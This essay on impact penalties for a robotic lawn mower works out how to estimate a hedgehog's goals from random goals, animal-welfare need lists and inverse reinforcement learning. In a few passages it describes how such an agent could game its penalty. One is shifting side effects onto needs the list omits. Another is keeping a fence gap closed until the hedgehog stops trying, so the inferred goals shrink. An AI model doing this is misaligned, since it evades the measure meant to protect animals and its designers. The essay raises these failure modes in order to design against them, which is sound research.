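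The idea of future tasks suits a hedgehog well, since it may want worms tonight and dry leaves for a nest in autumn. But the method assumes that complicated tasks are usually combinations of simple ones, so protecting the simple ones is enough. This assumption can fail for an animal with limited time. A hedgehog might be able to reach either its feeding ground or its nest before dawn, but not both.

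The same paper identifies a problem with the stepwise baseline. Suppose the mower opens a gate to get through, and a dog will later come in if the gate stays open. A stepwise penalty that accounts for later effects applies when the mower opens the gate. But once the gate is open, the dog's arrival is part of the baseline, so the mower has no reason to close the gate. A baseline that runs from the start of the task gives the mower a reason to close it.

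*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an agent that doesn't need to know what others value. The agent imagines changing places with another individual, estimates the reward it would expect there, and gives that estimate some weight in its decisions. The paper tests this with a simulated robot and a cat that could injure each other by colliding. The more weight the robot gave to the cat's position, the fewer cats it harmed. It also took longer to learn to survive, because unharmed cats stayed on the grid and remained a danger.

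The method worked because the researchers had made collisions bad for both the robot and the cat. It fails when the two have different needs. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that, unlike a cat, is rewarded for plugging itself into a wall. A mower that imagined itself in a hedgehog's place would value long grass, so it would rate the animal as well off in an uncut meadow and badly off asleep in its nest, and might keep it from going home. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that some harms, such as a fall from a height, are bad for most bodies. But a mower can't get an infected wound or go hungry, so it has no experience of these harms to project onto a hedgehog.

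### Do an animal's abilities rise and fall together?

Turner and colleagues suspect that random goals worked in the experiments because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are strongly correlated. For instance, breaking a machine in a factory makes it harder to produce many different things. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) uses a similar idea to help an agent whose goals are unknown. It trains a helper to keep as many future states as possible open to that agent, on the grounds that agents with different goals tend to need some of the same things.

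For some harms this is clearly true of hedgehogs too. A dead hedgehog can't pursue any goal, and one with a severed leg will do worse at almost all of them. Random goals also distinguish fairly well between lasting and temporary changes. Turner and colleagues (2020) prove that if an individual can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, its attainable utility for any goal scored between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most $1-\gamma^k$ of the maximum. If a mower makes a hedgehog walk ten squares out of its way, and it can walk back, the loss is at most 3.9% with $\gamma = 0.996$. The loss from a fence the hedgehog can't cross has no such limit, even if the mower could open the fence at any time.

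The correlation is weaker when the animal loses one particular thing. Suppose the mower blocks the square with the only water bowl. With random scores, the hedgehog loses 0.0004, the difference between the best of 49 squares and the best of 48. With random squares, it loses 0.02. Blocking a bare patch of lawn gives the same figures. Including thirst in the model would help, as it does with empowerment, but only for things the animal needs to survive. The captive mink could live without their swimming bath, so losing it would hardly affect their ability to achieve random goals, even though they worked hard to reach it.

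Many random goals are also ones that no animal could have. If the state includes which of the 49 squares have long grass, there are about 560 trillion possible patterns for each position of the hedgehog, and the hedgehog can't cut grass. If each goal is to reach one complete state, a living hedgehog could achieve almost none of them, so the average loss from killing it is practically zero. Dividing by the hedgehog's total ability would correct this in principle, but a sample of ten goals would almost always contain none that it could achieve, so the calculation would be zero divided by zero.

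Some inaccuracy in the goals may be tolerable. In the comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), riceissa objects that an AI system would need a detailed understanding of human values to tell how much it affects people. Matthew Barnett replies that slightly wrong goals are probably less dangerous in a penalty than in a reward that the system maximizes. That seems right, but it applies to goals that are nearly correct. Random goals for a hedgehog are mostly irrelevant to it, and the few that matter, such as finding water, count no more than the rest.

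### The assumption of perfect planning

The formula for $V^h_g$ uses the best policy in $\Pi_h$. If that set includes every policy the hedgehog's body allows, the formula describes a perfect planner. For such a planner, as with empowerment, an approaching mower causes almost no loss until it is too close to avoid. But if hedgehogs fail to run 85% of the time, as in the mower trials, and then stay put until the mower kills them, its approach has already reduced their expected abilities by 85%.

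Assuming that the animal plans perfectly can also exaggerate a loss. A perfect planner would already use the gap that the neighbour cut yesterday, so closing it would count as a substantial loss even for a hedgehog that would never have found it.

A designer could instead use a model of how hedgehogs actually behave. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues allow for this, since their value functions can describe what others achieve with their existing habits. But realistic estimates of what an animal can achieve are available mainly for goals that animals actually have. Researchers can watch hedgehogs look for food, return to their nests or try to escape, and estimate how often they succeed, but they can't watch one try to spend as much time as possible on a randomly chosen paving stone.

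## Sampling an animal's goals from lists of welfare needs

Hedgehogs' goals include finding food and getting back to a nest, and welfare scientists have been compiling lists of such needs for about sixty years. A designer could sample auxiliary goals from one of these lists instead of giving random scores to squares of lawn. The result is a *needs-based prior*, in which the probability of each goal depends on the needs welfare scientists have identified for that species.

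### From Five Freedoms to Five Provisions

The earliest of these lists covered only room to move. In 1965 the British government's Brambell committee on intensive farming recommended that farm animals be free to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom themselves and stretch their limbs, according to the equine charity Brooke (2015). In the early 1990s John Webster expanded this list into the Five Freedoms: freedom from thirst, hunger and malnutrition; from discomfort and exposure; from pain, injury and disease; from fear and distress; and freedom to express normal behaviour.

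In *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking*, Mellor (2016) explains that "freedom from" originally meant "as free as possible from", but that many people came to read it as complete freedom. No animal can be completely free from thirst, because thirst makes it drink. A goal prior therefore shouldn't include never being thirsty. A better goal is being able to reach water in time, which a designer can calculate.

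Mellor and Reid proposed the Five Domains model in 1994 to judge how much an experiment would harm the animals in it. Four domains cover nutrition, the physical environment, health and behavioural interactions. The fifth is the animal's mental state, which assessors infer from evidence in the other four. For example, a thin cow has probably eaten too little and so is probably hungry. The early versions dealt with harm, and a 2015 revision added pleasant experiences. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) then divided the behavioural domain into interactions with the environment, with other animals and with people.

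The model is for assessing animals, but carers also need to know what to provide. In *Moving beyond the “Five Freedoms” by Updating the “Five Provisions”* (2016), Mellor revised the practical advice that accompanied the Freedoms and paired each provision with a welfare aim. Good nutrition, for instance, means ready access to fresh water and a healthy diet, to minimize thirst and hunger and make eating a pleasure.

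*Updating the Five Provisions* (Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor, 2026) renamed three of the five provisions. The five are now good nutrition, good living space, good health, appropriate choices and integrated care. Integrated care means delivering the other four consistently over time and across everyone who deals with the animal.

"Appropriate choices" replaced "appropriate behaviour". For a choice to be appropriate, the animal's actions must lead to meaningfully different outcomes and the choice must suit its abilities, since trivial choices don't engage an animal and impossible ones may frustrate it. Littlewood and colleagues add that the value of choice depends on whether the options give the animal control over outcomes that matter to it, and not simply on the number of options, which is a direct objection to counting squares of lawn.

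### Turning a list into a goal prior

The Provisions are a convenient starting point because many of them include things an animal could reach. But they are addressed to carers, so the designer has to rewrite each one as something the hedgehog could bring about. For example, "provide fresh water" becomes "reach water". Each goal also needs a deadline. The list below is only an illustration, and hedgehog specialists would need to help write a real one.

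| Provision | Goal for the hedgehog | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Good nutrition | Reach water | One day |
| Good nutrition | Eat enough for the night | Dawn |
| Good living space | Have a sound nest | The start of winter |
| Good health | Reach cover from a threat | One minute |
| Appropriate choices | Meet a mate | The end of the breeding season |

Separate deadlines remove the need for a single horizon, which could hardly suit both a search for water and a dash for cover.

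A list of a hedgehog's needs should include the behaviours that matter to the hedgehog itself, rather than everything hedgehogs do in the wild. Dawkins (2023) uses this criterion in *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, pointing out that being caught by a predator is natural too, and that an animal may search constantly for food because it is short of a vital nutrient.

Many goals also need a threshold, such as how much food is enough. Neufuss, Pullen and colleagues (2026) had to set similar thresholds for chimpanzees in *Developing and validating a holistic welfare assessment tool for zoo-housed great apes*. They wanted indoor enclosures to let the animals travel above the ground for long stretches. Based on a chimpanzee's arm span and its ability to jump gaps, they rated an enclosure as dense if it had at least one rope, pole or other support for every 3 cubic metres, and as sparse if it had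 no more than one for every 10. They admit that such thresholds are partly subjective, but stating them lets other people examine and dispute them.

The rest is arithmetic. Let $G_i$ be the set of states that satisfy need $i$, and $T_i$ its deadline. The hedgehog's ability to meet the need is its best chance of getting there in time:

$$V_i(s) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_h} P(\text{reach } G_i \text{ within } T_i \mid s,\ \pi,\ \pi_{\text{mower}})$$

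Here $\Pi_h$ should contain only behaviour that a hedgehog could manage, which is also what the condition about suitable challenges requires. The designer then gives each need a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. These weights are the goal prior, and the penalty is

$$d(s_t;\, s'_t) = \sum_i w_i \max\big(V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t),\; 0\big)$$

A program can go through a whole list of five needs. Sampling becomes useful when each need has many versions, such as drinking from different sources in different weather. But a small sample may leave something out. For example, ten draws from five equally weighted needs will miss any particular need about 11% of the time.

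### The blocked nest

Suppose the hedgehog can reach 61 squares, as on the open lawn, and can meet all five needs within them. The mower's dock then blocks one square at the edge, which holds the hedgehog's nest. If each auxiliary goal is to reach one square, and all squares are equally likely, the hedgehog loses one goal in 61, or 1.6%. If the goals are the five needs, equally weighted, it loses one in five, or 20%.

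If the dock blocks a bare square instead, the loss is still 1.6% when goals are spread over squares, but zero when they are drawn from the animal's needs. Sampling goals from needs therefore gives different losses for blocking a nest and blocking a patch of grass, unlike sampling them at random.

The 20% loss assumes that the hedgehog can't replace the nest in time. If it loses the nest in June and has a 90% chance of building another before winter, the loss is only 2%. A designer who thinks 2% is too low could add a sixth need, somewhere to sleep by dawn. But with equal weights, blocking the nest in November would then count as losing two needs out of six, or 33%, although the harm to the hedgehog is the same as before.

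The deadlines also affect how the penalty treats death. If the mower cuts the hedgehog off from its only water in summer, the direct loss is 20%. If the model includes dying of thirst, the loss rises to 60%, because the hedgehog also loses its chance of a winter nest and a mate. Killing it outright is a 100% loss, because it then can't eat tonight or run for cover either. Killing the hedgehog therefore counts only five times as much as blocking its nest, so the mower would accept up to a 20% risk of killing it to avoid blocking the nest. That is surely too high, so this penalty would also need a separate term for death.

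### Weights from experts

Equal weights are easy to choose, but they make a domain count for more when the designer divides it into more needs. One remedy is to give each domain a fixed share. If living space counts for 25%, the designer can divide "nest" into any number of needs, and losing all of them will still count for 25%. *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model* (Hampton, Hemsworth and colleagues, 2023) describes a roughly similar approach, the Benchmark method, in which experts first value the conditions within each domain and then weigh the domains against each other.

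Somebody still has to supply the numbers. Hampton and colleagues found that few studies that scored animal welfare with the Five Domains model reported how they chose their experts, and knew of none that had tested whether a different panel would give the same scores. They include some of their own earlier work in this criticism. Mellor and colleagues concede that nobody can determine the relative impact of different feelings, and the model has excluded numerical grades from the start because they would suggest more precision than is possible.

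Littlewood and colleagues reply that such criticisms don't apply to the Provisions, because nobody scores them or adds them up. That is a fair defence of the Provisions as advice to carers, but a designer who attaches weights to them can't use it.

Expert scores can also measure how poorly a need is being met, rather than how important it is. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) advised the European Commission on fur farming. Its experts scored 33 possible welfare problems by severity, duration and frequency. The top five for mink were restricted movement, inability to explore or forage, too much or too little stimulation, skin injuries and stress from handling. Neither hunger nor thirst made the top five, presumably because farms supply food and water. The scores are useful for finding welfare problems on farms,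 but a mower that used them as weights would have little incentive to avoid a hedgehog's water bowl.

### Weights from what animals will pay

Some of the evidence can come from *consumer-demand experiments*, in which an animal has to work for access to a resource and researchers measure how much work it will do. Dawkins mentions hens that learned to peck a key for straw and pigs that learned to operate a switch for heat.

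The model case is an experiment on farmed mink by Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*. A manuscript version, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, gives the design. Eight male and eight female mink each lived in an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven extra compartments. Six of these held one resource each: a pool of water 20 centimetres deep, a raised platform, novel objects that changed daily, a second nest site, toys, and a plastic tunnel. The seventh was empty, to show how much the mink wanted extra space alone. The researchers left the doors unweighted at first, then added weights of up to 1.25 kilograms. They kept each setting for a week and recorded every visit.

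They calculated value in four ways. The *reservation price* is the heaviest door an animal will push. *Total expenditure* is the price of a visit multiplied by the number of visits, added up over the experiment. *Consumer surplus* is the area under a graph of demand against price. *Elasticity* is how steeply visits fall as the price rises, on logarithmic scales. If visits hardly fall, the animal presumably finds the resource hard to do without.

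These measures can disagree. Suppose a hedgehog pushes through a door to water four times a night, whether the door weighs 0.25 or 1 kilogram. It visits an extra feeding place 20 times a night at the lower weight and five times at the higher. Elasticity is 0 for the water and −1 for the feeding place, which suggests that water matters more. But over one night at each weight, the hedgehog pushes a total of 5 kilograms to reach water and 10 to reach the feeding place, which suggests that the feeding place matters more. In the mink experiment, the pool came first on all four measures.

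Mason and colleagues then denied 14 mink one resource at a time for 24 hours. Cortisol in the urine rose by 50% without food and by 34% without the pool, and these increases did not differ significantly. Some of the increase without the pool may reflect exertion rather than distress, because cortisol rose most in the mink whose activity rose most (r = 0.70).

Blocking the second nest site or the empty compartment caused no increase. This doesn't show that mink don't need nests, because a farm cage has its own nest box. If a designer set weights in proportion to these increases, food would get 60%, swimming 40% and nests nothing, which would be disastrous for a hedgehog with only one nest.

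Other conditions of the test matter too. *Using economic techniques*, a conference abstract about a four-year study of mink, reports that the four measures agreed well, but that elasticity depended on how much effort it initially took to reach a resource. This makes sense, because quadrupling the weight of a door doesn't quadruple the total effort if the animal already has a long walk to reach it. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* describes the overall evidence on swimming as mixed, although demand experiments consistently show that mink value water to swim in.

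Dairy cows show how much such values can vary. In *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed* (2017), von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues had cows push a weighted gate, and the cows worked at least as hard for pasture as for fresh feed. They worked hardest to get outside in the evening. But *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior* reports that cows free to choose spent from 8% to 72% of their time on pasture, depending on the study. The cows that spent 8% had grown up indoors. Weights for a hedgehog might similarly need to depend on the time of day, with its nest counting for more towards dawn, and on what the animal is used to.

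It would be hard to run such an experiment on wild hedgehogs. The mink could get each resource only through its weighted door, but a hedgehog that won't push a heavy flap to reach a water bowl may be drinking from a nearby pond. Keeping hedgehogs in cages would solve that problem, but might change what they want. The test can also spoil the reward. Dawkins describes heifers that pressed a panel for 15 minutes of lying down and then had to stand up again to make another choice, which may have made lying down less attractive.

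### What the lists leave out

The Provisions are written for animals that somebody looks after. Scientists have also applied the Five Domains to wild animals, including stranded whales and free-roaming horses (the example in *A Ten-Stage Protocol for Assessing the Welfare of Individual Non-Captive Wild Animals*). But Hampton and colleagues found no published assessment that accounted for unintentional or indirect harm. Studies of rat control, for example, left out the poisoning of other wildlife. This is a serious gap for someone designing an impact penalty, which is mainly meant to reduce unintended harm.

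Some entries on the lists are conditions rather than options. The physical environment domain, for example, includes noise, smells and heat that an animal can't escape. If a designer rephrased noise as the goal "reach somewhere quiet", the penalty would be zero as long as the garden had one quiet corner, even if the hedgehog had to leave that corner to eat. Mellor and colleagues count an opportunity as good for an animal only if there is evidence that the animal uses it, whereas the penalty counts the loss of the opportunity either way.

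A list for a whole species also leaves out differences between individuals. If half of all hedgehogs depend on garden ponds and the rest never visit them, an average weight for ponds will be too low for the first group and too high for the second. Littlewood and colleagues ask carers to adapt each provision to the animal's age, abilities and past experience. A carer who knows the animal can do that, but a mower that meets an unfamiliar hedgehog at night probably can't.

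The penalty doesn't protect needs that are missing from the list. If the list doesn't mention leaving the garden, the mower can close the gap in the fence without penalty, as long as the hedgehog can still find water, food, cover, a nest and a mate on its own side. Worse, an agent trying to keep its penalty low will tend to shift its side effects onto whatever the list omits.

Such omissions are likely. Mellor and colleagues don't consider their examples exhaustive, partly because nobody knows what feelings accompany senses that humans lack, such as echolocation or the detection of electromagnetic fields. Nielsen and colleagues describe the evidence on specific behavioural needs as extremely limited even for raccoon dogs and chinchillas, which people farm. People also tend to interpret "needs" in law as the minimum that keeps an animal alive and healthy, which leaves little room for choice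 or pleasure. Littlewood and colleagues think the term could be extended to cover both.

Mental states are the hardest welfare needs to translate into goals. Being unafraid isn't a location, so a designer can list reaching cover as a hedgehog's goal instead, but the hedgehog may reach cover and still be terrified. Defining the goal as the feeling itself would require a way to predict what the animal feels.

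### Mixing the list with random goals

A rough list may still be much better than none. If an expert set the nest's weight twelve times too low, at 1.7% instead of 20%, the penalty for blocking the nest would still be slightly higher than with goals spread evenly over the squares. The even spread does better only for things that the list omits or gives almost no weight.

A designer can hedge by combining the two priors:

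$$P(g) = (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{needs}}(g) + \lambda\,P_{\text{squares}}(g)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the share of goals that come from the squares. The penalty is an average over goals, so the combined penalty mixes the two separate penalties in the same proportions. The table uses $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Event | Squares only | Needs only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock blocks the nest | 1.6% | 20% | 18.2% |
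| Dock blocks a bare square | 1.6% | 0 | 0.2% |
| Fence cuts off 16 squares with nothing on the list | 26.2% | 0 | 2.6% |
| Death | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mixture keeps most of the protection for the nest and gives some protection to places that are not on the list. The penalty for the fence is now about a seventh of the penalty for blocking the nest. This would be too little if the 16 squares held something vital that was not listed, but a penalty based on the list alone would not count those squares at all.

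No theory determines $\lambda$. It should be higher the less the designer trusts the list, so presumably higher for a raccoon dog than for a mink. A higher value also brings back some of the penalties for harmless actions. A mower parked beside a sleeping hedgehog puts three squares out of the hedgehog's reach, which counts for 4.9% with squares only and 0.5% with the mixture. Since 0.5% is far below the 18.2% for blocking the nest, a designer could choose a penalty weight $\beta$ that lets the mower work near a sleeping hedgehog but keeps the dock off its nest.

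## Inferring an animal's goals from its behaviour

A list of welfare needs assigns every hedgehog the same goals, even though one hedgehog may depend on a pond that its neighbour never visits. Recordings of an animal's behaviour might show what it is trying to do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

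### From tracks to goals

No animal does the best thing at every step, so most of these methods assume only that an animal is more likely to do something the more reward it earns. In the *maximum-entropy* version, the probability that the animal takes a path $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi \mid R) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{R(\xi')}}$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward along the path and the sum covers every path the animal could have taken. Of all the distributions that match the animal's average behaviour, this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond the data.

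Suppose a compost heap and a flower bed are equally far from the hedgehog's nest, and in 100 nights it goes to the heap 73 times and to the flower bed 27 times. The difference in reward is then $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. If it never goes to the patio, the best-fitting reward for the patio is minus infinity. To avoid this, the designer has to add an assumption, for instance that extreme rewards are unlikely or that neighbouring places have similar rewards.

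For long tracks, a program scores one action at a time. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, use

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is again the value of taking action $a$ and then doing as well as possible, but the reward $r$ behind it is unknown. Getting from a recording to a penalty takes five steps:

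1. Convert the recording into states and actions, such as squares of lawn and moves between them.
2. Estimate how each action changes the state.
3. Choose what the reward may depend on, such as position, time of night or distance from cover.
4. Search for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable, and test it on recordings left out of the search.
5. Use that reward as the goal $g$ in $V^h_g(s)$, the hedgehog's attainable utility, and penalize the mower for lowering it relative to the baseline.

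The last step depends on why the hedgehog sometimes went to the flower bed. Those 27 visits may have been mistakes. Economists who fit the same formula usually assume instead that the decision maker knows something the observer doesn't, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Perhaps the hedgehog goes to the flower bed on nights when there are more slugs there. The table sets the heap's reward at 1 and the flower bed's at 0.

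| Place the mower blocks | Loss if the hedgehog plans perfectly | Loss if flower-bed visits are mistakes | Loss if they have unseen reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compost heap | 1 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| Flower bed | 0 | None (a gain of 0.27) | 0.31 |

If the visits are mistakes, the mower helps the hedgehog by blocking the flower bed. Assuming the hedgehog has unseen reasons for them seems more sensible for an animal looking for food, but the tracks fit both explanations equally well.

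The designer can also learn little from the tracks about how bad death is for the hedgehog. If the designer adds the same amount to the reward of every state in which the hedgehog is alive, the predicted route and the loss from blocking the heap stay the same. But the loss from death grows, because the hedgehog would lose that amount at every later step. The designer could determine how bad death is from recordings only if the hedgehog had knowingly risked its life for something, which would be hard to establish.

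### What researchers have inferred about animals

In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to infer the goals of freely moving animals. They raised *C. elegans* worms at 20 °C, with or without food, then put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end and tracked them for an hour. The model's states were the temperature a worm experienced and how fast that temperature was changing, since a worm doesn't know where it is on the plate. The fed worms behaved as if 20 °C was rewarding, while the starved worms behaved as if they were trying to escape it. A worm's goal therefore depended on its history, which someone watching only the plate would not know.

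The plate had no food on it. The fed worms presumably headed for 20 °C because they had found food at that temperature before, so the method identified the cue they followed but not their need for food.

An animal's goals can also change within a single recording. Earlier, Ashwood and colleagues modelled the reward as varying smoothly over time. Zhu and colleagues instead assumed that animals switch between distinct goals, and their model better predicted how mice moved through a labyrinth. In that model, the chance of a switch depends only on the current goal. But a mouse that has just drunk is less likely to want water, so *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) adds a small neural network that tracks what the animal has done so far.

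The recordings came from ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth of 127 locations for seven hours. One location had water, which a mouse could collect at most once every 90 seconds. Sheng and colleagues divided the recordings into 238 tracks of 500 steps each. Using their model, they found three goals, which they identified as getting water, going home and exploring. The model typically gave the mouse's actual next move a probability of 52%, compared with 42% for a version with only one goal.

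The researchers chose the number of goals themselves. They settled on three, partly because the labyrinth had only two obvious attractions, although predictions kept improving up to six goals, the most they tried. With only two goals, the model might have merged exploration with another goal, and a penalty based on those two goals would not have protected exploration.

Sheng and colleagues also simulated an agent that sometimes gave up on its destination and headed back to the start. The chance that it gave up rose by 15 percentage points each time it met a barrier. Their method identified reaching the destination and returning to the start as separate goals. Similarly, if a mower keeps turning a hedgehog back, the hedgehog might appear to want to go home when it has only given up on getting where it was going.

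An inferred reward is more convincing if it correlates with a signal in the animal's brain. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) used 159 sequences of behaviour from mice in an arena with no food or other external reward. They divided the behaviour into ten units, such as grooming and sniffing, and inferred a reward for each transition from one unit to the next. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with dopamine in the striatum, part of the brain's reward system.

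A correlation of 0.3 is encouraging, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation, which is too little to tell whether a particular behaviour matters to a mouse. Wu and colleagues describe dopamine as a teaching signal that shapes behaviour, so even a perfect correlation would not show how the mouse felt.

Dividing behaviour into separate units can hide part of it. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) model behaviour as a changing blend of components because a mouse can groom and turn at the same time. However, their method of recovering rewards is practical only with a limited number of separate states, and they tested it in a simulated grid whose rewards they already knew.

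Other animals also make goals harder to infer. If a hedgehog avoids a corner because a larger hedgehog feeds there, an observer who models only the first hedgehog will infer that it dislikes the corner. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020) analysed 26 trials in which ten captive guppies started in one corner of a tank with a shelter in the opposite corner. They inferred that the fish valued swimming in the same direction as the group more than heading for shelter. But each recording lasted less than half a minute and ended when the first fish reached the shelter, so the study could not measure how much the fish valued being inside.

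Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, infer a separate reward for each animal in a group. They applied their method to five pairs of mice that received a reward only when both went to the same place. In each pair, one mouse tended to lead and the other to follow. The followers valued being close to their partners more than the leaders did (p = 0.026), but they may have valued it only because it helped them get the reward.

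Zhang and colleagues let the reward depend only on the positions of the two mice and the distance between them. They explain that without this restriction, the reward could have depended on almost anything in the task. If a mouse also cared about a smell in one corner, the model could only have represented this as a preference for that corner.

All these animals were in settings built by researchers, most of which offered one or two obvious attractions. A garden 20 metres across, divided into half-metre squares, has 1,600 locations, about 13 times as many as the labyrinth, even before the model includes weather, season or other hedgehogs. Wild animals may also behave less consistently than captive ones, as Schafer and colleagues note. A designer would probably need to combine tracks from many hedgehogs, which would lose some of the individual detail that made the method attractive.

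### Why behaviour doesn't settle the question

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. The maximum-entropy formula avoids this answer, since it predicts that an animal with zero reward moves at random, but many other rewards can still explain the same behaviour. A hedgehog that visits the compost heap every night may want the food in it or the shelter it provides. If a machine replaces the heap with a bowl of cat food, the hedgehog loses nothing if it wanted food, but a great deal if it wanted shelter.

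A harder problem is that animals make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of two hidden things: a reward $R$, and a *planner* $p$ that turns the reward into a policy $\pi$, with all its biases and errors:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the animal's behaviour, $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every possible reward, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour. They were writing about people, but the proof applies to any species.

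Suppose a hedgehog always goes to the compost heap. It may want to be there and be good at getting what it wants. It may hate the heap but plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would help. Or it may want nothing and go there out of habit. The second explanation is absurd, but no record of the hedgehog's movements can rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't choose between these explanations by preferring the simpler one, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well. The absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it again. An explanation in which the hedgehog is rewarded for doing exactly what it does is simpler still, because it doesn't have to describe the animal's biases.

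Inferring an animal's goals from recordings of its behaviour requires assumptions about its goals or mistakes that don't come from the recordings. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational. We have much less reason to trust such judgments about a hedgehog.

### The frozen hedgehog

In trials with a bladeless mower, hedgehogs ran away in only 15 of 100 encounters. If running and staying are the only choices, the maximum-entropy formula gives staying in front of the mower a reward $\ln(85/15)$, or 1.73 units, higher than running. A penalty based on this reward would penalize the mower for driving away, as if hedgehogs wanted it nearby.

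But a freezing reflex that works 85% of the time would produce the same figures in hedgehogs that badly want to escape. Repeating the trial a thousand more times would give a more precise percentage but not help us choose between the two explanations.

### Turtles and lamps

Sea turtles usually hatch at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach tends to be over the sea. Where there are lamps behind the beach, many hatchlings crawl inland, and heat, predators and cars kill them. Biologists call this an *ecological trap*, in which an animal prefers something that harms it because a cue that once led to a good outcome no longer does.

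Suppose that 90 of 100 turtle hatchlings crawl towards a lamp and 10 towards the sea. The formula then makes the lamp worth 2.2 units more than the sea. A machine that switched off the lamp or put up a barrier between the beach and the road would incur a penalty for taking away what the turtles appear to want, even though either action would help protect them.

Taking the goal "reach the sea" from a welfare list solves only half of the problem. A perfect planner could reach the sea with or without the lamp, so a machine that installed a new lamp would incur no penalty. The designer also has to model how hatchlings actually behave. If the model shows that the lamp reduces their chance of reaching the sea from nearly 100% to 10%, installing it incurs a substantial penalty. Recordings of hatchlings are essential for building this model, even though inferring the goal from them gave the wrong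 result.

Gardens can contain traps, such as a pile of branches stacked for a bonfire, which can attract a hedgehog looking for a nest. If a machine moved the pile before anyone lit it, a penalty based on the hedgehog's visits would count the move as a harm.

### The animal that has never been outside

A hedgehog raised in a walled garden has never visited the garden next door, so a designer can't infer from its tracks how much it would value going there. Zhang and colleagues warn that estimates for situations the animals never entered depend largely on the method's assumptions. If the designer assumes that unvisited places are worth nothing to the hedgehog, the mower can block a newly opened gate without penalty.

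Confinement may also change what an animal wants. Philosophers call preferences *adaptive* when people stop wanting what they cannot have. The cows that spent only 8% of their time on pasture had grown up indoors, and their preferences may have adapted in a similar way, though they may just have been wary of an unfamiliar place. In either case, inferring that they had little interest in pasture would fit their current behaviour but would not show what they would choose after a month outside.

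This gives the mower a bad incentive if it regularly updates its estimate of the hedgehog's goals. The mower could keep the gap in the fence closed until the hedgehog stops trying to get through, which would reduce the penalty for keeping it closed later. The designer should therefore estimate the goals from hedgehogs that the mower has not affected, and not let the mower revise that estimate from behaviour it has influenced.

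### How to narrow the possibilities

Watching an animal in more than one setting removes some of the ambiguity. Yamaguchi and colleagues used plates with temperatures ranging from 14 to 20 °C, 17 to 23 °C and 20 to 26 °C. On the first plate, the fed worms gathered near the warm end, which by itself would suggest that they like warmth. On the third they gathered near the cool end, so they were seeking about 20 °C. Similarly, watching a hedgehog in gardens where food and shelter are in different places could show whether food or shelter draws it to a compost heap.

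If an animal always chose optimally, observing it in enough different environments could in theory identify its reward, apart from harmless changes such as the choice of units. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this is not enough when the animal makes unknown kinds of mistakes. For example, tracks from a hundred beaches, some dark and some lit, would show that sea turtle hatchlings follow light, but not whether they want light or use it to find the sea.

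Another approach is to model the animal's mistakes. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that an animal acts sensibly on beliefs that may be wrong, and estimate its beliefs and rewards together. They tested this on a simulated forager that could open either of two food boxes. The forager thought food appeared in the first box with a probability of 0.2 per time step, but the true probability was 0.15. The method recovered the forager's rewards and mistaken beliefs.

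But Wu and colleagues had built into the method how the task worked and which facts the forager might be wrong about. A designer could do the same for turtles by allowing for the belief that bright light means the sea, but only if the designer already suspected that turtles make this mistake.

Bayes' rule shows exactly what the recordings can contribute. The probability of a reward and planner, given the data, is

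$$P(R, p \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid R, p)\,P(R, p)$$

where $P(R,p)$ is how plausible the combination was beforehand. Suppose biology makes it 99 times as plausible that hatchlings are trying to reach the sea as that they want lamps. If both explanations predict the same tracks, the odds are still 99 to 1 after a million tracks. Here the prior knowledge does all the work.

Where explanations predict different behaviour, tracks of the animal's movements can help a great deal in choosing between them. This suggests using a prior based on a list of the animal's needs to decide which goals are plausible, and using tracks to fill in the details. For example, the list would include drinking, and the tracks would show which pond a particular hedgehog drinks from. An error in the list could then remain uncorrected however much the animal is tracked.

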